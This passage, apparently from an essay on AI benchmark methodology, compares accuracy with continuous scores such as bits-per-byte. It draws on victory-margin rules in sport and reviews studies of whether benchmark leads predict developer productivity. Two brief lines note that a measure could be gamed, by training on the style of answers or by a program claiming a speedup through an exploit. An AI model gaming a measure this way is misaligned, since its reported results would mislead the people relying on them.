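Magnusson and colleagues also tried scores that use the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The *probability margin* is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one, averaged over the questions. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.35, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.60. Both get the question wrong, so both score zero for accuracy on it, but their margins are −0.05 and −0.55.

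The margin followed accuracy closely and was not much of an improvement, and the same was true of other scores that penalise probability on wrong answers. For small models, two simpler scores were better predictors, the probability of the right answer alone and the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong. These did at least as well as any other score at most small sizes and helped on five of the ten benchmarks. Closer to the full training budget, accuracy and the margin tended to do better.

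A likely reason is that a very small model has learned few of the answers, so it is mostly chance whether the right option scores slightly above a wrong one. The probability the model assigns to the right answer can still rise steadily as it learns about the subject. On two coding benchmarks that were too hard for the small models, switching from accuracy to this probability raised decision accuracy from near chance to 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, the switch helped only when the researchers also scored the large models by probability.

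In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a similar measure, *bits-per-byte*, on 30 benchmarks. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives the right answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A model that gives a 16-byte answer a probability of 1 in 256 scores 8 bits divided by 16 bytes, or 0.5. Lower scores are better.

When models of 150 million parameters had to predict the ranking of models with a billion, bits-per-byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks:

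| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 51% | 90% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 74% | 95% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93% | 93% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73% | 73% |

The measure also reduced the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 73% of the benchmarks. But on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

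The 90% figure probably overstates how much a continuous measure helps to predict ordinary scores. Heineman and colleagues' definition of decision accuracy uses the same measure for small and large models, so the small models' bits-per-byte is used to predict the large models' bits-per-byte. The mathematics results in *DataDecide* show that predicting bits-per-byte can be much easier than predicting accuracy. The two studies also share several authors and use the same 25 collections of text for this test.

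*Signal and Noise* also shows that discarding part of a test can preserve its predictive power. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by how far apart they placed different models relative to the random variation during training. The top 16 subjects gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole test. Earlier reviewers had found mistakes in many of the noisiest subjects.

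In both studies, the researchers trained models on different texts and then recorded the probabilities, with nobody gaming the measure. A developer who wanted a high total probability could train a model on the style of the answer options without teaching it which were right. The results therefore support recording continuous measures during development, but they don't show that such measures would remain valid as public targets.

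### Victory margins in sport

From 1998, American college football's Bowl Championship Series combined polls with computer rankings to choose the two teams for its title game. Rankings that counted victory margins gave coaches a reason to run up the score against weak opponents, so from 2002 the organisers barred the computer rankings from using them.

Statisticians objected that the ban discarded useful information. One of them, Hal Stern, later called on his colleagues to boycott the system. Jeff Sagarin, who supplied one of the rankings, continued to publish a second version that included margins, which he considered better at predicting future games.

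In 2018 the NCAA, which governs college basketball, introduced a team ranking that counted victory margins only up to 10 points, so that teams would gain nothing by running up the score. Two years later it dropped the capped margin but kept an uncapped measure of points scored and allowed per possession.

The World Football Elo Ratings, which adapt a chess rating system to national teams, offer a compromise by giving more credit for larger wins but adding less for later goals. A two-goal win moves a team's rating 1.5 times as far as a one-goal win, and a three-goal win moves it 1.75 times as far. Each further goal adds 0.125 to the multiplier.

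The parallel between football and AI is limited, because a cap discards less real information about a program that registers a hundredfold speedup through an exploit than about a football team that wins by 50 points. The program may be no faster at all, whereas the team is probably very good, even though it ran up the score.

### Do AI benchmarks predict outcomes outside the test?

Most of the evidence so far uses one test to predict another. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) instead describe 28 cases of deployment in education, healthcare, software and law. In one, a widely used hospital system for detecting sepsis missed 67% of cases, although it had done well in internal validation. These examples show that a good test result can be misleading, but they can't show how strongly scores and outcomes are usually related, because they don't compare the two across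 a sample of systems.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) studied more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers doing professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress reduced the time they took by 8%, with larger gains on analysis than on work in which the model had to use tools. Merali used model progress and training compute as predictors, not benchmark scores. Benchmark scores also rise with release date, so they might have predicted the time saved, but this remains to be tested.

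*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a benchmark lead matters in practice. It compares the same developers with and without Claude Fable 5. A US export-control directive cut off all access to the model from 12 June until 1 July 2026, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

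The criterion was the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that became part of a project within seven days. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, to allow for changes that affected everyone. A second analysis covered 1,208 developers who switched to a newer model at one of five upgrades in 2026. The table gives the estimated changes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

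| Outcome | With access to Fable 5 | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Merged changes per week | not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Failed automated checks | not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The result answers a question buyers ask, whether more work gets done with a system that leads on the benchmark, but it is not a correlation across many systems.

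The criterion was nearly saturated, which is a serious weakness. Before Fable 5's release, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so any model could add at most 7.3 points. Many of them also didn't use Fable 5 for all their work when it was available. For pull requests made with it, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The upper end exceeds the 7.3 points available, so data from the suspension alone can't rule out a large benefit.

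The upgrades give a much narrower interval, but those developers chose when to switch. The rate of merging within an hour was about 75%, which left more room to improve, but it didn't change either.

A merge is also weak evidence of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The study identified pull requests by looking for the model's name in their descriptions. Only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code include it, though pull requests that name the model were merged about as often as those that don't.

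Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. In that case, the benchmark might correctly identify the model that is better at hard problems and still fail to predict everyday output. A study of harder tasks, with someone other than the author judging the code, could find a difference that doesn't show up in merge rates.
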